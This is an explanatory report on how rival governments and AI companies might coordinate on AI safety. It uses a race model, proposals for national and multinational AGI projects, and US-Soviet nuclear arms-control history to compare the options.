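# Coordinating AI safety between rival governments and between private developers

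## Who would coordinate, and on what

In the autumn of 2026, rival governments and rival companies were both negotiating over AI safety. In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a line for dealing with serious incidents, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Meanwhile Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three leading American AI companies, were planning a joint standards body that would work without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Both governments and companies have a reason to cooperate, since a serious accident with one party's system could harm all of them, but a party that slows down or discloses too much may lose its lead. It is far from clear which group can overcome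 this problem more easily, and the answer may depend on the type of agreement.

Much of the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In official American texts, "super intelligence" (SI) is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, not for AGI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a September White House statement that uses "SI" where the Chinese State Council's statement uses "AI". In a state AGI project, a national government owns or directs the effort to build AGI. Large projects of this kind have so far only been proposed. A private developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Safety coordination is any arrangement by which competitors act together to reduce the dangers of AI,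 from sharing a finding to stopping work.

Governments and private developers negotiate from different positions. Presidents Trump and Xi are bargaining over systems that companies build, so firms that were not part of the talks would have to carry out most of what the two might promise about AI models. Anthropic or OpenAI can change its own practice directly. Governments can compel the firms under their jurisdiction and put pressure on each other in ways no company can. Three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

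### Five kinds of coordination

Sharing findings is the least demanding form of coordination. For example, a developer might tell others about a trick that makes models ignore their safety rules, or about a new way criminals are using its product. The developer usually gives up little by sharing, and the others can decide whether to act. American companies that share information with competitors must still consider antitrust law, which forbids collusion. In July 2026, Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a bill to exempt AI companies that share information about threats from antitrust law, as Mills (2026) noted in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*.

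Joint research goes further, because people from both sides have to work on the same problem and see how the others approach it. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2018 workshop, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues presented an early collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind researchers as a model for the field. The researchers had developed a way to train a system through human feedback. People compare samples of the system's behaviour, and the system learns to produce more of what they prefer.

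To set common tests and standards, the parties agree on what a model must pass before release and perhaps on who judges the results. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had begun talking before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The US and Chinese governments plan something looser, an exchange of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A shared standard can delay someone's product, and whoever drafts it can favor their own. Mills reported critics' charge that the leading companies' proposals would partly serve to entrench incumbents against smaller rivals.

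Incident warnings are even harder to coordinate. An incident channel is a standing line for warning another party of a serious accident or loss of control. Whoever uses it must admit early, with incomplete facts, that something has gone wrong, and must admit it to the party best placed to exploit it. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to set up such a channel. Berkowitz pointed out that when they announced it, it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify a call or what each side would tell the other. Whether either side ever uses the channel depends on those details.

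Finally, restraint agreements delay, limit or forgo some development or release. They are the most demanding because a party gives up part of what it is competing for. Amodei called for restraint in the title of his September 12, 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The governments' dialogue, by contrast, involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

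They did agree on one narrow restraint. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition", AsiaOne reported. That is probably why they could agree on it. The ranking of the five kinds is therefore rough. It reflects how much each kind usually requires the parties to give up, and a restraint that requires little of anyone can come sooner than a research partnership that would open one side's laboratory to the other.

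Duettmann and colleagues recommended early cooperation on concrete, low-stakes matters to create precedents and mechanisms that could support harder kinds of coordination later. This is plausible, but it assumes that easy cooperation will build the trust needed for the harder kinds. Two parties might exchange testing methods for years without coming closer to an agreement on restraint.

### Five questions

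Whether an arrangement of any of these kinds is likely to hold depends on a handful of conditions:

1. Does each side gain from it?
2. Can each side check that the others comply?
3. Can the parties share safety knowledge without giving away capability?
4. Can anyone punish a breach?
5. Are the parties able to commit?

An agreement on AI safety must first offer its parties some gain, because nobody can force a great power, or in most cases a company, to join. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, compare AI safety to goods such as a stable climate, which are open to everyone and which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. A company that spends money on safety bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with its rivals. Each company is therefore tempted to let the others pay (economists call this free-riding), and together they spend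 too little.

Blomquist and colleagues describe an exception, which they take from the economist Mancur Olson. An actor with enough resources and enough at stake may find it worthwhile to provide the good whatever others do. A great power might do this for AI safety, for instance by enforcing standards that mainly serve its own interests. They warn that great powers acting separately can still drive each other to race, which would reduce the safety they provide.

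An agreement that benefits everyone can still fail without verification, which is how each party checks that the others are keeping it. Without these checks, a party that keeps its promise cannot know whether it is the only one doing so, and suspicion can end the agreement even if nobody has cheated.

A limit on how capable a model may become is harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count. The chips in a data centre look the same whatever they are computing. Inspectors could test the model itself, but the developer might have another one that it has not shown them. Closer inspection would resolve more of these doubts, but inspectors who see enough to be sure that a rival is complying may also learn enough to copy its methods.

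The third question is about dual-use knowledge, which helps make a technology safer but also more powerful or more dangerous. For example, researchers studied training through human feedback as a way to get systems to do what people want, and it later became a standard step in turning raw language models into chatbots that people would pay for. A developer that shares such a method with a rival improves the behavior of the rival's model but also makes the rival a stronger competitor.

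Blomquist and colleagues call this the entanglement of safety and capability. In their view, work on some safety measures advances capabilities, while other measures require advanced capabilities. How much this matters depends on what is shared. News of an accident reveals much less than a training method does, and a rule on when to report accidents reveals almost nothing.

Punishment matters most when a single breach could bring a large gain, as secretly continuing to train a model during a pause might. No court can enforce a judgment against the American or Chinese government, so each would have to punish the other itself, by leaving the agreement or cutting off trade. Companies can sign contracts that a court will enforce, provided the law allows the agreement. An industry body can also expel a member, but expulsion only hurts a company if customers, insurers or regulators care about membership.

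A party may stand to gain from an agreement and sincerely intend to keep it, but still be unable to. A president can sign an agreement that the next president abandons. If a chief executive promises to hold back a model, investors can replace him with someone less patient. And when a government makes promises about AI models, it commits companies that may have strong reasons to look for a way around them.

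### How the field looked in 2018

Researchers were comparing governments and companies as possible coordinators well before either of the 2026 negotiations. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on emerging technologies, brought together about fifty people for its 2018 strategy meeting on AGI. They included staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain as well as academics and security specialists. In the resulting white paper Duettmann and colleagues went through governmental, military and private actors in turn, and set a possible AGI race against two earlier races. Their comparison, in condensed form:

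| | Nuclear race | Space race | AGI race, as seen in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | The prospect of killing millions discouraged governments from letting coordination fail | An interest in the technology itself, along with pride and military advantage; losing was bearable | Large profits for private firms; falling behind could be catastrophic |
| Who can take part | National governments, because of the expense | At first only governments; joint projects can outspend those who stay outside | Perhaps even small groups, as costs fall and developers share models openly |
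| Monitoring | Enrichment needs distinctive resources, and satellites can see the sites | Satellites can see the launch sites | Dangerous and civilian work are hard to tell apart, and nobody knows what hardware is necessary |

Duettmann and colleagues concluded that an AGI race might be harder to manage than either of the others. Much of their argument is in the row on who can take part. The International Space Station attracts partners because no outsider can easily match their combined spending, but a small group that could build AGI alone would have little reason to join a comparable project. They also saw a risk of war. The closer one party came to AGI, the stronger the others' incentive to stop it, potentially whatever the consequences, and that party would find it very hard to prove that its system was safe and its intentions good.

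They were pessimistic about governments. They wrote that states had arguably pursued the wrong goals in the nuclear race. Large institutions move slowly, and committees have a poor record of carrying out long, multi-step plans. They thought the American federal government had been losing its ability to implement any policy since roughly the 1970s, and they expected Congress, the White House and the courts largely to ignore AGI in the near future. The Chinese government seemed to them to decide faster and understand the technology better, but neither trait is much evidence of whether it would keep an agreement with a rival. They also reported general scepticism that anyone could persuade states to use less AI in their armed forces.

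Duettmann and colleagues put their hopes in individuals and companies, who are freer to act. Researchers and firms could write down good practice before governments regulated, and shun those who ignored it. Official enforcement might follow. Respected scientists could also refuse to work for a company with a bad reputation. But Duettmann and colleagues recognized that social pressure, which works when little is at stake, may be too weak for AGI, where there might be no second chance to learn from a mistake. They also doubted that a Chinese company's public commitments would signal much compared with a statement from the country's political leaders.

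The boldest private promise Duettmann and colleagues could point to was in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. Duettmann and colleagues welcomed the promise because it is public, so others can hold OpenAI to account. But the commitment is weak, because the wording leaves room to argue over whether a given rival is safety-conscious enough, and OpenAI would have a stake in the answer.

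In 2017 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute tried to identify every project seeking to build AGI and found 45. Just over half were in the United States and nearly all the rest were in allied countries. The few in China or Russia had strong ties to Western organisations or to international academia. Most of the 45 belonged to universities or for-profit companies. Relatively few had military connections, and those were American academic projects funded by military bodies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Many of the projects collaborated or shared staff. Duettmann and colleagues saw these findings as a sign of a relatively cooperative field. That was a fair reading, but sharing staff and publishing together did not mean the projects had agreed to give anything up.

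By late 2026 the strongest public models came from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models that anyone can download came from Chinese developers and were some months behind. The American government now treats the American lead as a matter of national defence and controls which AI chips Chinese buyers may have. Officials therefore now license and try to track the hardware that was an unknown in the 2018 table.

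## Proposed government AGI projects, and a model of the race

If a government took over AGI development from its companies, fewer competitors would remain, but they might be more hostile to each other, so it is not obvious whether the race would become safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that helps to answer this. Its competing "teams" can be states or companies, so the two can be compared on the same terms.

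### The race model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, which depends only on the winner's precautions, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this implies a disaster affects every team equally.

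A team values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave aside enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The upper limit μ expresses how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, which rarely decides a race when capabilities range from 0 to 10 but often does when they range from 0 to 1. The value of μ depends mostly on the technology, and Armstrong and colleagues saw little hope of changing it except by steering research towards approaches that reward risk-taking less.

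The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Because all the teams are in the same position, they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

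Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. This changes the result only if the team would otherwise have lost to its best rival by less than ε. Since every capability between 0 and μ is equally likely, the chance of this is ε/μ, however many rivals there are. On average, the rival's victory would have been worth s(1 − e) to the team, and the team's own victory is worth s, so the team gains se by winning instead. Its expected gain is therefore εse/μ.

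There is also a cost. The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and that victory is now more likely, by ε, to end in disaster. The expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

If this gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions, so s = min(1, μ/(ne)), which matches the paper's result. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. The equilibrium is stable because a team gains by cutting precautions when everyone's safety is above the equilibrium level and by adding them when it is below.

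### Two states and five companies

Let μ be 1. For two states with an enmity of 1, s = 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5. For five companies with an enmity of 0.4, s = 1/(5 × 0.4) = 0.5. Both races end in disaster half the time, so greater enmity can offset the benefit of having fewer teams.

The risk here depends only on the product of n and e, so replacing the five companies with two national projects would make the race safer only if enmity rose by a factor of less than 2.5. With an enmity of 0.8, for example, the two projects would choose s = 0.625, and the chance of disaster would fall to 37.5 per cent. These enmity figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. The model also assumes equal enmity between all teams, whereas an American company may mind losing to a Chinese developer more than to another American company.

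The payoffs in Armstrong and colleagues' model are enough to calculate the value of an agreement, although the model does not include agreements. If every team took full precautions, the expected payoff would double in both examples, from 0.25 to 0.5 for each state and from 0.34 to 0.68 for each company, which gives both groups a good reason to agree.

The two races differ in how much a party could gain by cheating. If the other state kept its promise of full safety, a state would do best to secretly lower its own safety to about 0.82, which would raise its payoff from 0.5 to 0.54. A company in the same position would go no lower than 0.9 and would gain only 0.01. The state's cheating would create a 12 per cent chance of disaster, and the company's a 3 per cent chance. In this example, the two races are equally dangerous without an agreement, but an agreement between the states would need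 stronger checks and punishments. The companies would gain less from cheating entirely because their enmity is lower, but there are more of them to monitor.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also examined how knowing about capabilities changes teams' behavior. If each team knows only its own capability, capable teams have room to be careful, while weak ones take more risks. A team with capability x chooses a safety level s = x/(ne − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1.

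If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader only has to worry about the team in second place. Call the gap between them Δ. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety lower than the leader's by Δ. That is worth doing if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which means if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, and it takes full precautions only if its lead is at least as large as e. With μ still at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster for the two examples:

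| What the teams know | Two states, e = 1 | Five companies, e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 50% |
| Only their own | 67% | 68% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 60% |

Ignorance is always the safest condition in the model. Which of the other two is worse depends on enmity and μ. At maximum enmity, teams that know only their own capability are at least as safe as teams that know everyone's, and safer when μ is above 1. When both enmity and μ are low, the order can reverse, as it does for the five companies.

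This complicates verifying an agreement, since inspectors checking a rival's project would probably also learn how advanced it is. But the model exaggerates the problem. Its teams can use information only to race, while parties to an agreement could also use it to confirm that nobody is cheating. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

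*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents conflicting views on openness and speed. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states are unsure of their rivals' abilities and intentions and may miscalculate, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger because it leads companies and countries to cut corners, which he says companies already do.

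Kreps focuses mainly on conflict between states, while the race model covers only accidents. Openness could reduce the risk of conflict but increase the risk of accidents. If AGI arrived soon, states would spend less time guessing about each other but would also have less time to make their systems safe.

### Whether racing is in a state's interest

The teams in the model choose only once, so they cannot punish a rival for cutting corners or earn a reputation for keeping promises. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models development as a series of rounds, and the number of rounds represents how far away powerful AI is. In each round, careful developers pay for precautions and advance at normal speed, while careless ones skip them and advance faster. The risk in that model also falls only on the careless developer. A company that expects to pay for its own accidents has some reason to be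 careful even without an agreement, but that reason is weaker when the damage falls on everyone.

Supporters of an AGI race often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing sacrifices some safety for speed, that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they seem, and that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. The last point is the most important for coordination, because a government that asks whether to race "whatever China does" ignores its own influence on what China does.

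*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic. In its model, the players race however large the catastrophe might be. In standard investment theory, the possibility of a costly mistake is a reason to wait, but waiting is less valuable if the first to finish gains a large advantage, because a player who waits may come second.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues implies the opposite. Suppose a team's own success is worth W, a rival's success is worth L, and a disaster is worth −D. If we rescale these so the team's own success counts as 1 and disaster as 0, enmity becomes (W − L)/(W + D). As D grows, enmity shrinks towards 0 and the teams take full precautions. Convincing leaders that a disaster would be terrible therefore has the same effect as making them less hostile to their rivals.

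The main question is probably whether holding back makes a state any safer. A government has little to gain from waiting if it expects its rival to release a dangerous system regardless. But if it thinks the rival would match its restraint, or at least slow down, the size of the danger becomes a reason to wait. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue more hopefully that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

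Enmity also depends on how bad losing would be. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or build a perfect defence against them. If he is right, a nuclear power that lost the race could still deter an invasion, so losing would be bad but bearable. Karl Mueller's chapter gives a reason not to rely on this. A government that wrongly feared losing its deterrent might attack its rival's AGI project.

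### What the proposals would change

Armstrong and colleagues suggested two ways to make the race safer. Teams could merge, which reduces the number of teams (n), or they could build trust, share technology or agree on common aims, which reduces the enmity between them (e). Most proposals for state or multinational projects would help with one of these but make the other somewhat harder.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the most confrontational proposal. In its 2024 report, it urged a programme like the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Such a programme could leave only one American team working on AGI, but its declared purpose of winning a race would be unlikely to reassure the Chinese government.

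In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make a centralized US AGI project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether there should be one. She thinks the government might not have to nationalize any company, because the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. The project could in effect prevent others from training the most advanced models by taking most of the necessary computing power, although it is disputed whether the law would allow this in practice.

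Her main argument for a single project is that it could pause more easily. AI companies have published risk thresholds at which they would stop development, but competition pressures them to continue. She points out that Anthropic's policy at the time allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A government project could apply one set of thresholds without the risk that another American developer would ignore them.

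Her seven safety features include rules for pausing and a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run, but a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people. At several points, such as before training began and before staff used the model internally, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for them to continue. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved.

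Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet make a convincing safety case for systems much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary. These pauses are the most fragile part of her proposal, because a government that had started the project to win would face strong pressure to relax the rules. She recognizes that fear of a rival could lead the project to tolerate some risk of catastrophe. Her remedies include keeping the office that tracks Chinese progress separate from the teams building AGI, so that those teams cannot exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. She says several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their own work less cautious.

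She also proposes that if the US pauses, its government should tell China, ideally provide evidence of the danger that others could verify, and begin to seek a non-proliferation treaty. To prepare, a separate team would develop ways to verify such a treaty. This team would work outside the project's secret core and could cooperate with foreign researchers.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects that merging the Western projects would reduce racing among them, though perhaps not by much. Teams within one project can still compete, and governments could regulate several companies instead of merging them. Competition also has some benefits for safety, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research partly to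 look more responsible than their rivals.

Combining Western computing power might extend the American lead over China, which would leave more time to pause later. In the race model, too, a leader chooses more safety when its lead is larger, provided everyone knows its capability. But the Chinese government might respond by speeding up, centralizing its own development or trying harder to steal the trained model. Forethought also thinks China might blockade Taiwan to slow the American project. The merged project might become more bureaucratic, and American leaders who had justified it as a way to beat China would find it politically harder to pause.

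Forethought tentatively concludes that centralization would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. A small group with sole control of the most advanced AI could use it to seize control of the country, and there would be no rival developers with the expertise to expose them. Forethought is very uncertain about this, and thinks that how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are.

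A multinational project is one way to limit that power. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes one modeled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and countries essential to making advanced chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The members would ban training frontier models outside the project, which would contract the work out to one or more companies.

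The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Releasing a model or settling its basic goals would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Because no vote can stop a powerful member from seizing the project, the proposal adds physical safeguards. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, the leaders of every founding country could shut down all the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model.

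Countries that stayed outside but agreed not to train frontier models would receive cheap access to the project's AI, a share of its equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries would lose access to AI-related trade. Forethought proposes encouraging China to join, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make this easier. But Chinese leaders might refuse to join a project in which their main rival had a majority, and there would then still be two teams.

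In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom, a co-author of the race model, proposes leaving AGI development to companies and reducing enmity through shared ownership. People, investment funds and governments around the world, including rivals of the United States, would be able to buy shares in the leading developers. In one version, a single country could own up to about 20 per cent of the leading company. Shares with more voting power could be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

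The race model shows why this might help. Suppose two states with an enmity of 1 bought a fifth of each other's projects and cared only about the financial returns. The winner would keep 80 per cent of the gains and the loser would receive 20 per cent, a quarter as much, so enmity would fall to 0.75. Safety would rise from 0.5 to about 0.67, and the chance of disaster would fall from a half to a third.

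Real governments care about security as well as profit, which limits how much owning shares in a foreign project would reduce their incentive to race. Bostrom concedes that the US government might restrict exports of the most capable AI, leaving foreign shareholders with dividends but without the technology. He accepts that investment would not at present make America's rivals abandon their own projects, though it might make those projects less urgent.

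Investors would also need to trust the US government not to seize the company. Bostrom suggests laws, treaties and public pledges, as well as data centres in several countries and switches with which a group of foreign governments could jointly turn off the company's computers. Persuading an American president to accept such switches would be difficult. The multinational project has the same problem.

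The table sets out how each proposal would probably affect the race. The entries on enmity are the least certain.

| Proposal | Number of teams | Enmity | Secrecy | Power to commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan-style project | One American team, against China | Higher, since the aim is to win | Very high | The government controls the work but wants to race |
| The same, with the safety features of Hastings-Woodhouse | The same | Somewhat lower if a pause leads to talks | High, except for research on verification | Stronger at home, through a board with legal authority |
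| One Western project, as Forethought describes it | One Western team, against China | Lower in the West, probably higher with China | High, with more attempts at theft | One body could pause, but politics might prevent it |
| Multinational project, as Forethought proposes it | One for all members, plus any country that refuses | Lower for countries that share the benefits | High, but spread over several governments | Strong on major decisions, if the safeguards work |
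| Open global investment, as Bostrom proposes it | One or several companies, plus foreign rivals | Lower, because rivals own shares | Lower than in a state project | Depends on property law and the host government's restraint |

### Would a state project make a treaty easier?

The strongest reason to think state projects would make international agreements easier is that governments would directly control the projects they were making promises about. An American president could order a state project to halt, rather than having to make several companies comply. If China also had a single project, a treaty would cover two organisations instead of a dozen, and verifying it might be simpler. Bostrom allows that a jointly run international project might have an advantage over companies when states want assurances about arms control.

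But the two governments would first have to want a treaty, and the way a state project began could make this less likely. Other countries would see the launch long before any offer of restraint. Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers three ways to discourage attacks on an AGI project: protecting it, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring rivals through openness or shared technology. Secrecy helps protect a project but makes it harder to reassure rivals. Threats are less effective against sabotage or cyberattacks because the victim may be unable to prove who was responsible.

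Secrecy would also limit the sharing of safety research. A company that discovers how to prevent a dangerous failure has some reason to publish the method, if only for its reputation. A state project with no domestic rivals would lack that reason, and officials would probably classify much of its work. Bostrom notes that the Manhattan Project was so secret that Harry Truman did not know of it as vice president. Hastings-Woodhouse's exception for verification research would help rivals check compliance with an agreement, but it would not help them make their own AI safe. Keeping safety methods secret could be self-defeating, since a disaster in a rival's project could harm everyone.

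A government can also gain much of the necessary control without owning a project. Forethought suggests that developers could need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. A president with that power could promise a limit in a treaty and enforce it at home by refusing approval. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, go further by proposing a "cartel" of leading states and companies. It would set common standards to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI.

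On balance, the treaty argument for a state project is weak unless regulation fails, which is a real possibility. Forethought admits that its judgement could be wrong because a new and poorly understood technology is hard to regulate. If the government could not control its companies by law, taking over their work might be the only way to keep its treaty promises. Even then, it would be better to agree on the treaty first, or at least to announce the project with an offer to negotiate, so that rivals had less reason to race.

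### What governments had begun by late 2026

In mid-2025 Bostrom wrote that no national government or international organisation was publicly known to be running a frontier AGI project. The American programmes announced since then have not changed this.

The largest is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. According to the government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, it brings together 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and the Energy Department's national laboratories to use AI in scientific research. In July 2026, federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects, an average of about $18 million each (Stan 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). By comparison, Forethought estimated that the largest single training run would cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if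 trends continued.

The Genesis Mission is an American government programme for using AI, and it leaves private developers to build frontier models. It only slightly resembles the Manhattan Project, although American officials compare the two in urgency and ambition. According to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, universities lead 168 of the mission's projects, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19. The subjects include nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing, and the article says the aim is not to train a bigger chatbot.

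Two announcements in the autumn of 2026 sounded more like a state AGI project, though neither put the development of AGI under government control. On September 29 Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). In early October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep the United States leading the world in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). The force has four members under Jay Clayton (Gulf News, *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, 2026), and it coordinates federal AI policy and deals with industry and public groups (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026).

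The government website that presents the Genesis Mission also declares that America is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and adds, "We intend to win it." Chinese officials have to judge whether this describes a science programme or a plan for dominance. If they assume the latter, the United States could provoke the reaction that Forethought expects from a centralized project, without having such a project that it could pause.

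## Nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union

The United States and the Soviet Union took about twenty-five years to develop ways of checking each other's promises about nuclear weapons. An agreement in 1963 only set up a direct communications line between their capitals. By the summer of 1988, Soviet inspectors were stationed at a rocket factory in Utah, with the right to stop and weigh large vehicles as they left.

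### Warnings without limits

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement in Geneva on June 20, 1963. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that broader measures would follow. According to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Hotline*, the American government wanted to reserve the line for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy. The two sides first used it in 1967, during the Six-Day War, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

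The hotline gave each side a way to warn the other, but neither had a duty to do so until an agreement of September 1971. The U.S. Department of State's text of the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* requires each side to immediately report any accident or unauthorized act that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a nuclear war. Each side must also report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems if they could risk a nuclear war, and announce planned launches of missiles that would leave its territory in the other's direction. The agreement does not limit weapons or provide for inspectors, and it has no end date.

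Neither side needed much verification because each usually wanted the other to believe its warnings. A government whose missile test might look like an attack protects itself by announcing the test. The agreement also names the events that call for a message, which the American and Chinese governments had not done when they announced their incident channel in 2026. Naming these events may be harder for AI. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a loss of control over an AI system might at first look like an ordinary software fault, and its developer might hope to fix it quietly.

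### What satellites could count

The 1971 agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which ran from November 1969 to May 1972 and ended with two further agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, since each side could respond to a better defence by building more missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range ballistic missile launchers for five years. During the talks, the Soviet Union had increased its land-based missiles from about 1,000 to about 1,500, while the United States had stayed at 1,054 since 1967, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a State Department account.

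The negotiators looked for limits that each side could check without entering the other's territory. To check compliance, they settled on "national technical means", the diplomatic term for satellites and other surveillance that a state operates itself. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's surveillance or deliberately hide anything from it.

Reliance on satellites for verification shaped what the two governments limited. Satellites could count missile silos and photograph submarines under construction, but they could not show how many warheads a missile in a closed silo carried. The Interim Agreement capped launchers but not warheads, just as the United States was fitting its missiles with several warheads each. Verification was probably not the only reason, because the Americans were ahead in warheads and had little wish to give up their lead. The competition then shifted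 to warheads.

Satellites did not settle every dispute either, because they could show new construction but not always its purpose. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, written by critics of the agreements, lists new Soviet silos among the alleged breaches. The Soviet government maintained that these were underground command posts.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

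Unlike missiles in fixed silos, the Soviet SS-20, first deployed in the 1970s, was mobile and easy to conceal. It carried three warheads and could reach Western Europe and most of Asia. In 1979 NATO offered to negotiate and decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's summary of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in November 1983, and formal negotiations resumed in March 1985.

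For a time the two sides discussed ceilings, such as 140 launchers each in Europe, but the treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987 banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A ban is easier to check than a ceiling because, once it has taken full effect, finding a single missile proves a breach. Under a ceiling, an inspector who finds a mobile missile still has to work out whether it is one of the permitted ones.

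The American government had been proposing on-site inspections for more than thirty years. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official history (Harahan, 1993), shows how abruptly practice then changed. A 1986 agreement among 35 countries allowed inspections of large military exercises, and five took place in 1987. The INF Treaty allowed the two superpowers more than 340 inspections in its first full year.

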